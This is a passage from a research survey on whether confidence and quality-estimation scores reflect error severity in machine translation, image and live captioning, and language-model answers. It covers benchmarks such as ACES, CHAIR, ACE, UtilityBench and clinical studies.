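*ACES* (2022) is a simple ranking test of this kind, with 36,476 examples covering 68 types of error in 146 language pairs. It can show which errors a score misses, but not whether the score falls in proportion to severity. COMETKiwi's results in the follow-up, also called *ACES* (2023), imply that it preferred the better translation in about 96% of cases with an omission, 88% with a punctuation error and 81% with a mistranslation. It did worse than chance when the faulty version contained untranslated text (45%) or was in the wrong language (35%).

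Omissions were therefore among the easiest errors for this separate model to detect, although log probability barely detected them in NLLB's output. Copied text is a problem for both kinds of score. When Kanojia and colleagues earlier replaced a whole English translation with the Russian original, the score stayed at 0.83.

### Newer tests

Translation quality scores no longer consistently miss negation errors. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested COMETKiwi on 1,850 pairs of correct and faulty English–Greek translations. The model gave the correct translation the higher score in 94.5% of all pairs and in 149 of the 150 with a negation error. The rate was only 89% for number errors and 72% for date and time errors, which could be just as harmful as negation errors in a prescription or an appointment letter. Five general-purpose models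 that measure similarity in meaning all did better in both categories, with rates of 93–100% for dates and times.

Results for one language may not apply to another. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that negation errors lowered COMET's scores sharply in Tamil and Telugu but had little effect in the other Indian languages tested. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) planted errors in the translations of idioms. For some kinds of error, COMETKiwi scored the correct version higher less than 60% of the time. MetricX-QE-24, a newer model, did so only about 70% of the time for most kinds.

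*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that two newer models, XCOMET and MetricX-24, also failed to penalise output in the wrong language (modern Chinese instead of English) when used without a human translation. Both did detect missing subjects and objects. None of the scores in the study reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title or rank.

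Most of these newer tests measure only whether an error lowers the score. Ki and colleagues also compared severity levels. In translations of texts about COVID-19, they planted minor errors, such as misspellings and synonyms, and critical ones, such as omissions and reversed meanings. The scores from XCOMET and MetricX fell as severity rose, which is fairly direct evidence that current quality-estimation scores are lower for severe planted errors than for mild ones.

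*Penalizing Length* (2025) found that quality-estimation scores depend on a translation's length even when the translation has no errors. With MetricX-24, a major error at the start of a passage largely outweighed the effect of length, but a minor error didn't. A low score for a long passage may therefore reflect its length more than any mistake in it.

### Comparing planted and real errors

Planted errors isolate severity, because the two versions of a sentence differ in only one respect. But planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, or may no longer be common in real translations. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that current language models mostly preserve negation when they translate, though slightly less well than they preserve positive statements.

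Testing on errors that researchers provoke can also make the worse detector look better. Dale and colleagues made NLLB hallucinate more often by weakening the influence of the original text on its output. A measure of how much the translation drew on the original scored 0.83 on these provoked hallucinations, compared with 0.72 for log probability. On natural hallucinations, log probability scored higher, 0.79 to 0.74.

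Ki and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they tested their method, AskQE, on both kinds of error. AskQE generates questions about the original text, answers them using the original and then the translation put back into English, and scores how well the answers match. For planted errors, the average score was 0.82 for the minor types and 0.68 for the critical ones. For real errors in biomedical translations, which professional translators had graded, it was 0.72 for minor and 0.69 for critical. Critical errors scored lower in both cases, but the gap was 0.14 for planted errors and only 0.03 for real ones.

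Even the gap of 0.03 may not be due to severity alone. Real translations had about two errors each, and Ki and colleagues graded each translation by its worst error. Translations with a critical error could also have been longer, harder or worse in other ways. Comparing translations of similar length with one error each, either critical or minor, would better isolate the effect of severity.

A small difference in averages doesn't help much with individual decisions. Ki and colleagues simulated a user who should accept translations with no errors or only minor ones and reject the rest. AskQE made the right choice 75.8% of the time, XCOMET up to 63.8% and MetricX 59.6%. But a rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed was right 74.2% of the time. AskQE generated an average of only 3.4 questions per translation, so this rule must have accepted nearly everything.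 XCOMET and MetricX therefore seem to have made the right choice less often than a user who accepted every translation would have.

The scores could still help avoid harm. The simulation treated a needless rejection and an accepted critical error as equally bad, and it set the thresholds by automatically sorting the scores into two groups. If accepting a critical error is 25 times as bad as a needless rejection, a less accurate filter could easily be the better choice. To check this, we would need to know how many critical errors each method let through.

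In both designs, quality-estimation scores contain some information about severity, beyond whether a translation has an error, but they can be badly wrong about particular kinds of severe error. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports the most extreme case, using translations of social media posts that people had graded for severity. Human quality scores fell from 2.33 for error-free translations to 0.29 for severely flawed ones, but the automatic scores rose. Bad translations that XCOMET scored highly made up 29% of the validation set.

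XCOMET probably rated many of the worst translations highly because they stayed close to the wording of the original post, even though they missed the meaning of a joke, a piece of slang or a cultural reference. These cultural errors affected 26% of the whole dataset and 47% of the bad translations that XCOMET rated highly. Releasing only the highest-scoring translations of such posts would therefore keep many of the worst ones.

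## Captions: invented objects and errors that mislead readers

Vision-language models take in pictures and produce text, including image captions, which are short descriptions that a blind person can have read aloud. Speech recognisers increasingly write live captions, which are running transcripts that deaf and hard-of-hearing people read during a broadcast or a meeting. Many readers can't compare a caption with the original picture or speech. Chen and Iyer (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, point out that errors in image descriptions are hard to detect without sight, whether the user is identifying medication or choosing an outfit.

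Ideally, a captioning model would have low confidence in the errors that mislead readers. Research usually tests whether uncertain words are more often wrong, rather than whether they mislead readers. One study of X-ray reports splits an error detector's results by severity, but no study seems to compare a captioning model's own confidence in severe and mild errors.

### Counting invented objects

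The usual measure of hallucination in image captions is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It relies on a collection of photographs in which people have outlined 80 kinds of everyday object, and which other people have captioned. A program finds the objects mentioned in a model's caption, treating "player" as a synonym for "person", for example. An object counts as invented if it appears in neither the outlines nor the human captions. This gives two rates:

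CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object / all captions

In one example, a model described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects in the caption (person, phone and bench) is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1. It still scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common measure of similarity to human captions, while a correct caption that left out the bench scored 0.54. On the main test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model.

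CHAIR doesn't weight errors by their consequences. An invented bench counts the same as an invented traffic light, and a caption that leaves out an oncoming car can get a perfect score, because Rohrbach and colleagues don't expect a caption to mention everything. Stairs aren't among the 80 objects CHAIR checks for.

The models that invented the most objects also tended to make mistakes that fitted the preceding words. One added a fork to a plate of broccoli, and "fork" was also the top prediction of a language model given only the words. An error like this could easily get a high probability, much like a plausible word that a speech recogniser fills in when the audio is unclear.

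### Are invented words less certain?

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested this with four captioning models. They calculated each word's predictive entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain. They then labelled by hand whether each verb in about 400 captions per model suited the picture. The table shows the percentage of unsuitable verbs at each level of entropy.

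| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8–1.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2.4–3.2 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Over 4.0 | 31 | 22 | 26 | 44 |

Verbs predicted with high uncertainty were clearly more likely to be wrong, and objects predicted with high uncertainty were more likely to be invented. But even in the most uncertain group, most verbs were right. One model's uncertainty was high (4.80) for "motorcycle" when the image showed a motorcycle covered in vines, and only slightly higher (5.29) for "cake" when the image showed candles.

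Xiao and Wang also trained several copies of each model to separate disagreement between the copies from the uncertainty within each one. Disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36) than uncertainty within copies did (0.13 to 0.30). All of these correlations are weak, and the labels record only whether a word was wrong, not whether the mistake mattered.

Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, used confidence to choose better captions. A captioning model normally considers several candidates and outputs the one with the highest overall probability, which may be a fluent sentence with one invented object. Their method works as follows:

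1. Generate 25 candidate captions and rank them by overall probability.
2. Give each object word a confidence score, using either the model's own probability or a second network trained to predict whether a word is correct.
3. Choose the first caption in which every object word passes a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data, so that at least 99% of the objects that passed were real.
4. If no caption qualifies, keep the original first choice.

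For the largest model, the share of captions containing an invented object fell from 2.79% to 1.81% with the model's own probabilities and to 1.74% with the trained network. For the smallest model, it fell from 11.01% to 9.87% with the probabilities and to 8.79% with the network, so the network was more useful there.

On 20,252 images, the trained network changed 5,401 of the largest model's captions, but only about 366 of those had contained an invented object. It left about 200 other captions with invented objects unchanged, either because the false object passed the threshold or because no alternative did. Some of the new captions were also vaguer, with "vehicle" instead of "car" or "fruit" instead of "apples". Vaguer wording avoids errors, but it would be little help to someone who needs to know which fruit is in a dish.

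Token confidence was much worse at judging how objects relate. Petryk and colleagues tested it on pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". The average word probability matched both captions to the right pictures in 27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing and 88.5% for people. A caption that confuses which of two cars is in front could therefore score about the same as a correct one.

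### Newer models and medical images

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) tested detectors of the same kind of object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. The best detector measured how the model's attention was spread over the parts of the picture, and had an AUROC of 0.766 on the smaller version of the model. Measures based on output probabilities did worse. For questions about radiology images, *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.69 for the average token probability of a small Qwen model.

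Self-reported confidence can be even worse. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) describes a test of six vision-language models on 4,102 images, nearly all brain scans. The models' average stated confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, and the most accurate model was also the most confident when wrong. Between 33% and 46% of all answers were confident errors. A confidence threshold would have to be close to 1 to catch most of these errors, harmful or not.

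*ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to testing severity. The researchers trained a detector on the internal activity of a model that writes chest X-ray reports, to predict whether each statement in a report was false. GPT-4o sorted the statements into four tiers, from those that would require emergency treatment to those with no clinical importance. For a statement such as "there is no pneumothorax" (collapsed lung), it graded the consequences of there being one.

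The detector had an AUROC of 0.875 for all statements and 0.896 for clinically significant ones. The 0.896 figure compares false significant statements with true significant ones, so it is fair evidence on the second question, whether severe errors are as easy to separate from correct outputs as mild ones. For this detector, they seem to be. But it had learned from labelled errors, so the same may not be true of the report-writing model's own confidence. The entropy of that model's output had an AUROC of 0.736, which Hardy and colleagues didn't split by severity.

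The detector's accuracy also varied within the significant group. Even among statements with the most extreme scores, it had an F1 of only 62% for those about a collapsed lung, compared with 91% for pneumonia. In one report, it gave a risk of just 0.08 to a statement ruling out consolidation, a sign of lung disease, although the radiologist's report didn't support the statement. The severity labels also contain errors. A clinician checked 30 statements that GPT-4o had put in the two lowest tiers and moved eight to a higher tier.

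Researchers can also overestimate severity. *RadMatch* (2026) used radiology reports with planted errors, all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know this graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A confidence score that caught all the invented findings would have flagged mostly harmless ones.

### Missed hazards and misread medicines

For blind users, the most dangerous error in a description may be an omission, which has no confidence score, just as a word missing from a transcript has none. *Small yet Assistive* (2026) presents a small model that describes surroundings for people with low vision. The model detected 66% of moving hazards but only 5% of changes in level, such as stairs and kerbs, probably because these were rare in its training data.

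Misread text is easier to link to a confidence score. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept diaries about their use of an app based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 entries, sometimes to identify medicines or confirm doses. When the questions concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained a hallucination, such as "100 mg" instead of "200 mg".

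Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, shows how a confidence score can miss such errors. He studied phone software that reads a photographed prescription and asks for a new photograph if the average confidence for the page is below 0.87. The average counts every character equally, so a clearly printed clinic address can keep it high even when a medicine is unreadable. For example, 480 characters at 0.95 and a 20-character drug line at 0.30 average 0.92. In his tests, the software found no prescription line in 15 photographs, but 11 of them still passed.

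One photograph that passed led the software to suggest a medicine called "ACEC2OFENAC", with the wrong frequency and a 60-day duration taken from the next line. Jayaraman ranks an invented medicine as the worst kind of failure, followed by a wrong detail and then an omission. This ranking, which is a design choice rather than a clinical finding, puts omissions last because the user still has the paper prescription.

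He also tried a simple check that accepted a photograph if the software could find at least one prescription line. Among accepted photographs, the share with an unreadable drug name fell from 42% to 21%, while the share of all photographs that were accepted fell only from 73% to 69%. The result is uncertain because he designed the check after seeing the photographs, which showed only 15 made-up prescriptions, and one person did all the handwriting. But it suggests that confidence is more useful for avoiding harm if it covers only the part of the page where errors are dangerous.

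Some newer benchmarks grade image errors by consequence. In *VIABLE* (2026), a language model judges answers for blind users, ranks up to two failures by severity, and puts advice that poses a physical risk in a separate category. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), which covers battlefield first aid, gives errors about bleeding or breathing a weight of 3 and errors about record-keeping a weight of 1. Its risk-weighted hallucination rate is the total weight of the errors divided by the number of questions answered. Five errors in 100 answers give a rate of 0.15 if they all concern bleeding, and 0.05 if they all concern records.

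This measure could help answer the first question, whether severe errors get lower confidence than mild ones. If they do, withholding the least confident answers should reduce the weighted rate by a larger proportion than the ordinary error rate. If confidence is unrelated to severity, both rates should fall by the same proportion.

Other severity scales are less suitable. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) scores visual errors from 1 to 3 and averages them, so adding two minor errors to a description with one major error lowers its severity from 3 to 1.67. In *Tone Matters* (2026), "severity" means how confident and specific the invented content sounds. The scale could therefore rate a vague but dangerous claim as mild, and comparing it with confidence scores would be partly circular.

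### Live captions weighted by their effect on readers

Research on live captions has concentrated on which errors interfere with understanding, rather than on the recogniser's confidence. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, developed the Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE) measure for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. It scores the impact of each error as

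I = 0.65 × E + 0.35 × D.

E measures how hard the correct word is to guess from the words around it. The missing word in "the ___ was barking" is easy to guess, while the one in "the meeting is scheduled on ___" is not. D is the difference in meaning between the correct word and the wrong one. Kafle and Huenerfauth chose the weights using comprehension questions that 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people had answered about texts with recognition errors. The score for a whole sentence is

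ACE = largest I / (log N − log n),

where N is the number of words spoken and n is the number of errors.

Their example is a 20-word sentence in which the speaker promises to "send it off to the lead recruiter for each of those teams". The first caption has "send it off to relief worker for each of those chains", and also drops "the" and an earlier "based". The second drops five short words, such as "to" and "of", but keeps the recruiter and the teams. Both have five errors, so their word error rate is 0.25. On the ACE metric, where higher is worse, the first scores 0.65 and the second 0.28. The second caption is ungrammatical, but a reader can easily tell what the speaker meant.

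ACE can still underrate dangerous errors. For a missing word, D is 0.05 times the number of letters, so dropping "not" scores 0.15 and dropping "information" scores 0.55. The measure also requires the correct transcript, which nobody has during a live broadcast.

Kafle and Huenerfauth showed 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people 45 pairs of captions. The captions in each pair had the same word error rate but different ACE scores. Participants preferred the captions with better ACE scores by a median of 2.5 points on a ten-level scale. ACE scores correlated with their ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.11 for word error rate. That comparison was unfair to word error rate, because the researchers had kept it between about 0.25 and 0.30, leaving little variation to correlate with the ratings.

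*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a survey of 216 regular caption users, who rated clips from live television. For captions from a speech recogniser, word error rate correlated with the ratings at −0.39, and ACE2, a newer version of ACE, at −0.29. The NER measure, for which trained evaluators grade each error's severity by hand, did about as well as word error rate, at 0.38 (positive because higher NER scores mean better captions).

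However, these ratings are a poor guide to harm. Participants in the earlier study could see the correct text above the captions. Television viewers don't have that text, and 43% of those surveyed didn't use audio with captions. Without either, viewers would have little reason to give a low rating to a fluent caption with a wrong number.

Kafle and Huenerfauth suggest combining an error's impact with the recogniser's uncertainty to warn readers about harmful errors, but they didn't test this. A live system could estimate the impact by comparing its chosen word with the next most likely ones, although this wouldn't help with missing words. Having a person check doubtful words would take time, and in the survey by Thompson and colleagues, a two-second delay lowered the average rating of recogniser captions from 5.20 to 4.81 out of 7.

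## Language models tested on errors with different costs

Language models allow more direct tests than speech recognisers or captioning systems, because researchers can give every question a cost and ask the model how confident it is. So far there is little sign that models are less confident in more harmful errors. In a study of radiology questions, models were slightly more confident in high-risk errors than in errors overall. On a benchmark with a cost for every error, confidence scores improve the results, but this may be only because they predict whether an answer is correct.

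### A benchmark with a cost for every question

UtilityBench, from Lei and colleagues, has 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing datasets on subjects such as medicine, law and coding. The other half have no valid answer, for example because information is missing or a premise is false, so the right response is to refuse. The error costs are based on judgments of 18,750 groups of four questions. At least two language models judged each group, and more models judged it if the first ones disagreed.

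On the 1,500 questions that 25 students also judged, the rank correlation between the students' ordering and the models' was 0.71. Some of this agreement could arise because both groups ranked medical mistakes as worse than algebra mistakes. To test this, Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' costs among questions from the same source 9,999 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71. The students and the models therefore also agreed, to some extent, on the ordering of questions from the same source.

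Lei and colleagues then compared 20 models on UtilityAUC, which is higher when a system ranks useful answers first and harmful errors last. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, more than any other model, but its UtilityAUC was 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.82, with 62% right. It refused 92% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. Those extra refusals would have helped Gemini's score even if all errors had been equally harmful. The comparison also used only whether each model answered or refused, not confidence scores, so it can't show whether confidence reflects harm.

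Gemini's caution doesn't seem to have depended much on the cost of an error. It refused to answer when asked for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands but given no diagnosis, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol. A wrong answer there had a cost of about 15. But Gemini also refused to name what two drinks had in common, although the question described both as cocktails and an error had a cost of only about 1. For both models, the losses from unnecessary refusals didn't rise much between low-cost and high-cost subjects, which suggests that neither became much more cautious when errors were worse.

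### Does confidence track cost or only correctness?

On a subset of 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues compared confidence scores with a signal that records only whether the model answered or refused. Self-reported confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.056 to 0.065 across five models. When the prompt also told the models to refuse if they weren't confident, the gain was 0.029 to 0.043, probably because the refusals already conveyed some of the same information.

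For two small open models, the researchers also tried token probabilities, which raised UtilityAUC by 1.1 to 3.0 points. When the prompt also asked for a confidence figure, the gain from token probabilities was 3.9 to 6.8 points, which fits Kim and Kang's finding that context affects how well these probabilities predict correctness. Self-consistency, the share of five sampled answers that agreed, changed UtilityAUC by −1.5 to +0.2 points.

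These gains don't by themselves show that models are less confident in costly errors, because UtilityAUC also improves if a score puts right answers above wrong ones and orders the wrong ones at random. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by shuffling the costs among the errors, as with AUGRC, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. If UtilityAUC were higher with the real costs than on average with shuffled costs, that would mean costlier errors tend to have lower confidence.

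The two speech recognisers both got a filler word and a drug dose wrong. If all six of their outputs had the same confidence score, each recogniser would have a UtilityAUC of 0.53. With their actual confidence scores and shuffled costs, both average 0.69, so this increase comes from predicting which outputs are correct. With the real costs, the recogniser that gave the wrong dose a lower confidence score has a UtilityAUC of 0.89, and the other has 0.49.

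Lei and colleagues don't report this test. Their appendix uses shuffling only to check whether students and language models agree about costs, which doesn't involve confidence. They prove that moving a costlier error further down the ranking raises UtilityAUC, but this doesn't show that real models rank errors this way.

A rough calculation suggests that correctness alone could explain a gain of this size. Suppose every wrong answer cost 5, which is close to the benchmark's average, so that errors did not differ in severity. Suppose also that a model got 70% of the answerable questions right and the rest wrong, and answered half of the unanswerable ones. If its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.7, its UtilityAUC would rise by about 6 points. The real costs vary so much that the gain would probably be smaller with them, so severity may still have contributed.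 The shuffle test would settle this, and it needs only the saved answers and scores.

Shuffling the severity values within each subject would also help. Otherwise, if a model was less confident about medicine in general, its confidence would seem to track severity, because medical errors tend to be more harmful.

### High-risk errors in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence in severe errors with their confidence in errors generally. The study gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked every wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. A smaller group of answers, classed as unsafe, directly supported an unsafe diagnosis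 or recommendation.

The researchers measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly. The score is 100% if the model always picks the same option and falls as its choices vary more. The table shows average confidence in four of the study's six settings.

| What the model was given | Correct answers | All errors | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 94.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
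| A clinician's explanation with one distracting sentence | 98.3% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 96.8% | 90.6% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 91.6% | 79.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

In all four settings, the models were 1 to 2.4 percentage points more confident in high-risk errors than in errors overall. The "all errors" column includes the high-risk ones, so the gap between high-risk errors and the rest must be larger. That gap was roughly 2 points when the models had only the question. A reviewer who started with the least confident answers would therefore have reached the high-risk errors slightly later than the others, on average.

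The difference is small and may depend on a few questions. Between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 most hazardous questions, and these questions account for at least a third of high-risk errors in the question-only setting. The 34 models are therefore not independent tests. The figures for unsafe answers are even less certain, because the models averaged only three or four each in that setting.

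The models were less confident in high-risk errors than in correct answers, so their confidence was of some use in detecting those errors. But about two-thirds of the high-risk errors in the question-only setting had a confidence of at least 80%, so a system that withheld only answers below 80% would have released them. Giving the models a clinician's explanation cut high-risk errors from 12.0% of answers to 2.6%, but more than half of those that remained had a confidence of at least 80%.

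Multiple-choice tests leave out errors of omission, such as failing to recommend an appropriate test or treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, found that most severe errors were of this kind. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so refusing to answer can also be dangerous. UtilityBench gives every unnecessary refusal the same penalty, which is probably too small in such cases.

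### Emergency patients sent to wait

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested whether low confidence signals that a model has badly underestimated how urgently a patient needs care. The test used records of 1,013 emergency-department visits, which language models had turned into conversations between a patient and a triage clinician. Eleven models read the conversations and scored each of five urgency levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The level with the highest score was the model's prediction, and that score was its confidence.

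Severe under-triage meant assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. For most models with at least ten such errors, average confidence in them was similar to or higher than average confidence in correct predictions. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two proprietary models in the test, were less confident when they made these errors. They also made fewer errors of two or more levels than several of the open models.

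Ten errors give only a rough estimate of a model's average confidence. If a model's individual confidence scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of ten would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. So some of the models that seem equally confident in severe errors and correct predictions could be somewhat more or less confident in the errors.

The recorded levels can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits that classified 32.2% of the urgency levels as wrong. It classified 3.3% as too low, so nearly 29% were too high. Some patients counted as severely under-triaged may therefore have been less urgent than their records say, and a confident model may have been right about them. This is less likely for severe errors than for mild ones, because the prediction and the record must differ by at least two levels.

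The choice to compare severe errors with correct predictions matters more. This is a reasonable test of whether severe errors look like correct outputs, but it doesn't show whether they get lower confidence than mild errors. Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.6 for both correct predictions and severe errors. If it's also 0.6 for mild errors, the score is probably useless for finding errors of any kind. If it's 0.4 for mild errors, the score flags those but misses the dangerous ones. Similarly, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 may give lower confidence to all their errors, with no additional drop for severe ones. Comparing severe errors with errors of a single level would help distinguish these cases.

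A nurse who wanted to recheck patients sent to wait would need a different comparison. It would cover only patients the model assigned level 4 or 5, and test whether the model was less confident about those recorded as level 1 or 2 than about those who really could wait. An average over all correct predictions includes many patients at levels 1 to 3, for whom the model may use its scores differently.

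### Different kinds of error

Even without severity grades, it helps to know whether confidence works equally well for different kinds of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each. Here, the verdict is whether another model's answer contains a certain kind of hallucination. The table shows averages for five decision models on 9,852 answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones.

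| Kind of hallucination | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up or unverifiable facts | 0.75 | 0.134 |
| Conflict with the source text | 0.74 | 0.093 |
| False facts | 0.70 | 0.103 |
| Contradictions within the answer | 0.70 | 0.136 |
| Ignored instructions | 0.64 | 0.145 |

Confidence was least useful for ignored instructions. These errors can be harmless, as when an answer lists six items instead of five, or serious, as when a recipe includes nuts for someone who asked to avoid them. Liu and colleagues didn't grade severity, so their results can't show whether the checkers were more confident about the harmless or the serious cases. They also measured a checker's confidence in its verdict, which may differ from the original model's confidence in its answer.

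The differences may come partly from the datasets. On one dataset, every checker was 12 to 18 percentage points more accurate on made-up facts than on false ones, but another dataset showed no consistent gap. The answers that ignored instructions all came from one dataset, so the low AUROC could reflect how its creators chose the examples.

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) found a kind of error that confidence scores barely detect. They asked models about passages that used familiar words with a special meaning, but left out the definition. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names on an attached list. A model that hadn't seen this definition gave the wrong answer about whether a distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list.

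On questions the researchers wrote with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong 44% of the time when a common word was redefined and 15% of the time when the words had their usual meaning. For redefined words, its self-reported confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Agreement between ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.56. Across all the invented-vocabulary questions, 41% of its errors were the same in all ten samples, and asking again is little help when the model misunderstands a word the same way every time.

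Wu and Xiao didn't grade severity either, but some mistakes on their questions could be expensive. One question asks how long a company must keep its insurance, which depends on how the contract defines "Term". On questions about contracts, a decision model's confidence was much better at detecting its own errors when the model was given a definition. AUROC rose from 0.64 without a definition to 0.87 with a short explanation based on the source. The explanation also changed which questions the model got wrong, so the two figures describe different sets of errors.

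### Telling models what errors cost

A model whose confidence doesn't reflect severity could still avoid harm by answering more cautiously when an error would do more harm. Lei and colleagues tested a prompt that told four models to consider the consequences of a wrong answer before deciding whether to answer. Compared with no additional prompt, it raised UtilityAUC by 14 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 10 for MiMo V2.5, but by only about 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna and less than 1 for Qwen3.7 Plus. A simpler prompt, which told the models to refuse if they lacked information or confidence, raised UtilityAUC by 7 to 13 points and worked better than the first prompt for three of the four models.

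The prompt about consequences left the models to judge how serious an error would be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident. But the models hardly changed how often they refused as the penalty changed, even when instructed to base the decision on their confidence. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same.

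Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, replacing an answer with a refusal whenever the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of each of the ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost 0, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. This supports the idea that confidence is more useful when combined with the penalty for an error. But every model still scored below zero, so refusing every question would have been better. The models were so overconfident that many wrong answers passed even the high thresholds.

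Other experiments found that models respond to stakes, but not by the right amount. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which the prompt told four leading models how confident they had to be to answer. The models refused more often as the required confidence rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that always refused. In another study that Moon describes, GPT-4o refused 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% confident.

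A higher refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is accounting for the consequences of an error. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and found that refusals depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the confidence it required. With a required confidence of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points.

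Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. For example, a model should give an answer with an 80% chance of being right if the required confidence is 50%, and withhold it if the required confidence is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the requirement and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

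Applying the threshold outside the model avoids this problem, but it requires confidence scores calibrated for the questions being asked. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of questions and used them on another, the external threshold did worse than adding the "I abstain" line at a required confidence of 75%.

Training might also help. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for one penalty did better at high penalties than an external threshold, but a single model trained to handle several penalties responded only weakly to them. This is a serious limitation when penalties vary from question to question, as they do in UtilityBench, because nobody can train a separate model for each one.

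## Experiments with people who see the scores

People who see a confidence score can combine it with their own knowledge of what an error would do, which the score doesn't include. A doctor who sees the same low score on a drug dose and on a greeting can check the dose and skip the greeting. To test how well people do this, researchers have given them quality labels, highlighted words, cautiously worded captions and slowed speech. These aids often changed which errors people caught, but people using them still missed many of the dangerous ones.

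### Doctors deciding whether to use a translation

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese had to decide whether to give patients instructions that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The instructions were 28 sentences from six real emergency-department discharge notes, which cover matters such as the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up.

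Each physician first judged all the sentences without help, then judged them again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality label based on the score from COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model. The other 35 saw a back-translation, which is the Chinese text translated back into English, again by Google Translate.

Three bilingual physicians had judged whether each translation was adequate and agreed on its clinical risk. The study is therefore one of the few with both a score and a harm grade for real translations. The table shows how many translations at each risk level received each label.

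| Label | Insignificant | Mild | Moderate | High | Life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the original | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of the meaning retained | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only some of the meaning preserved | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

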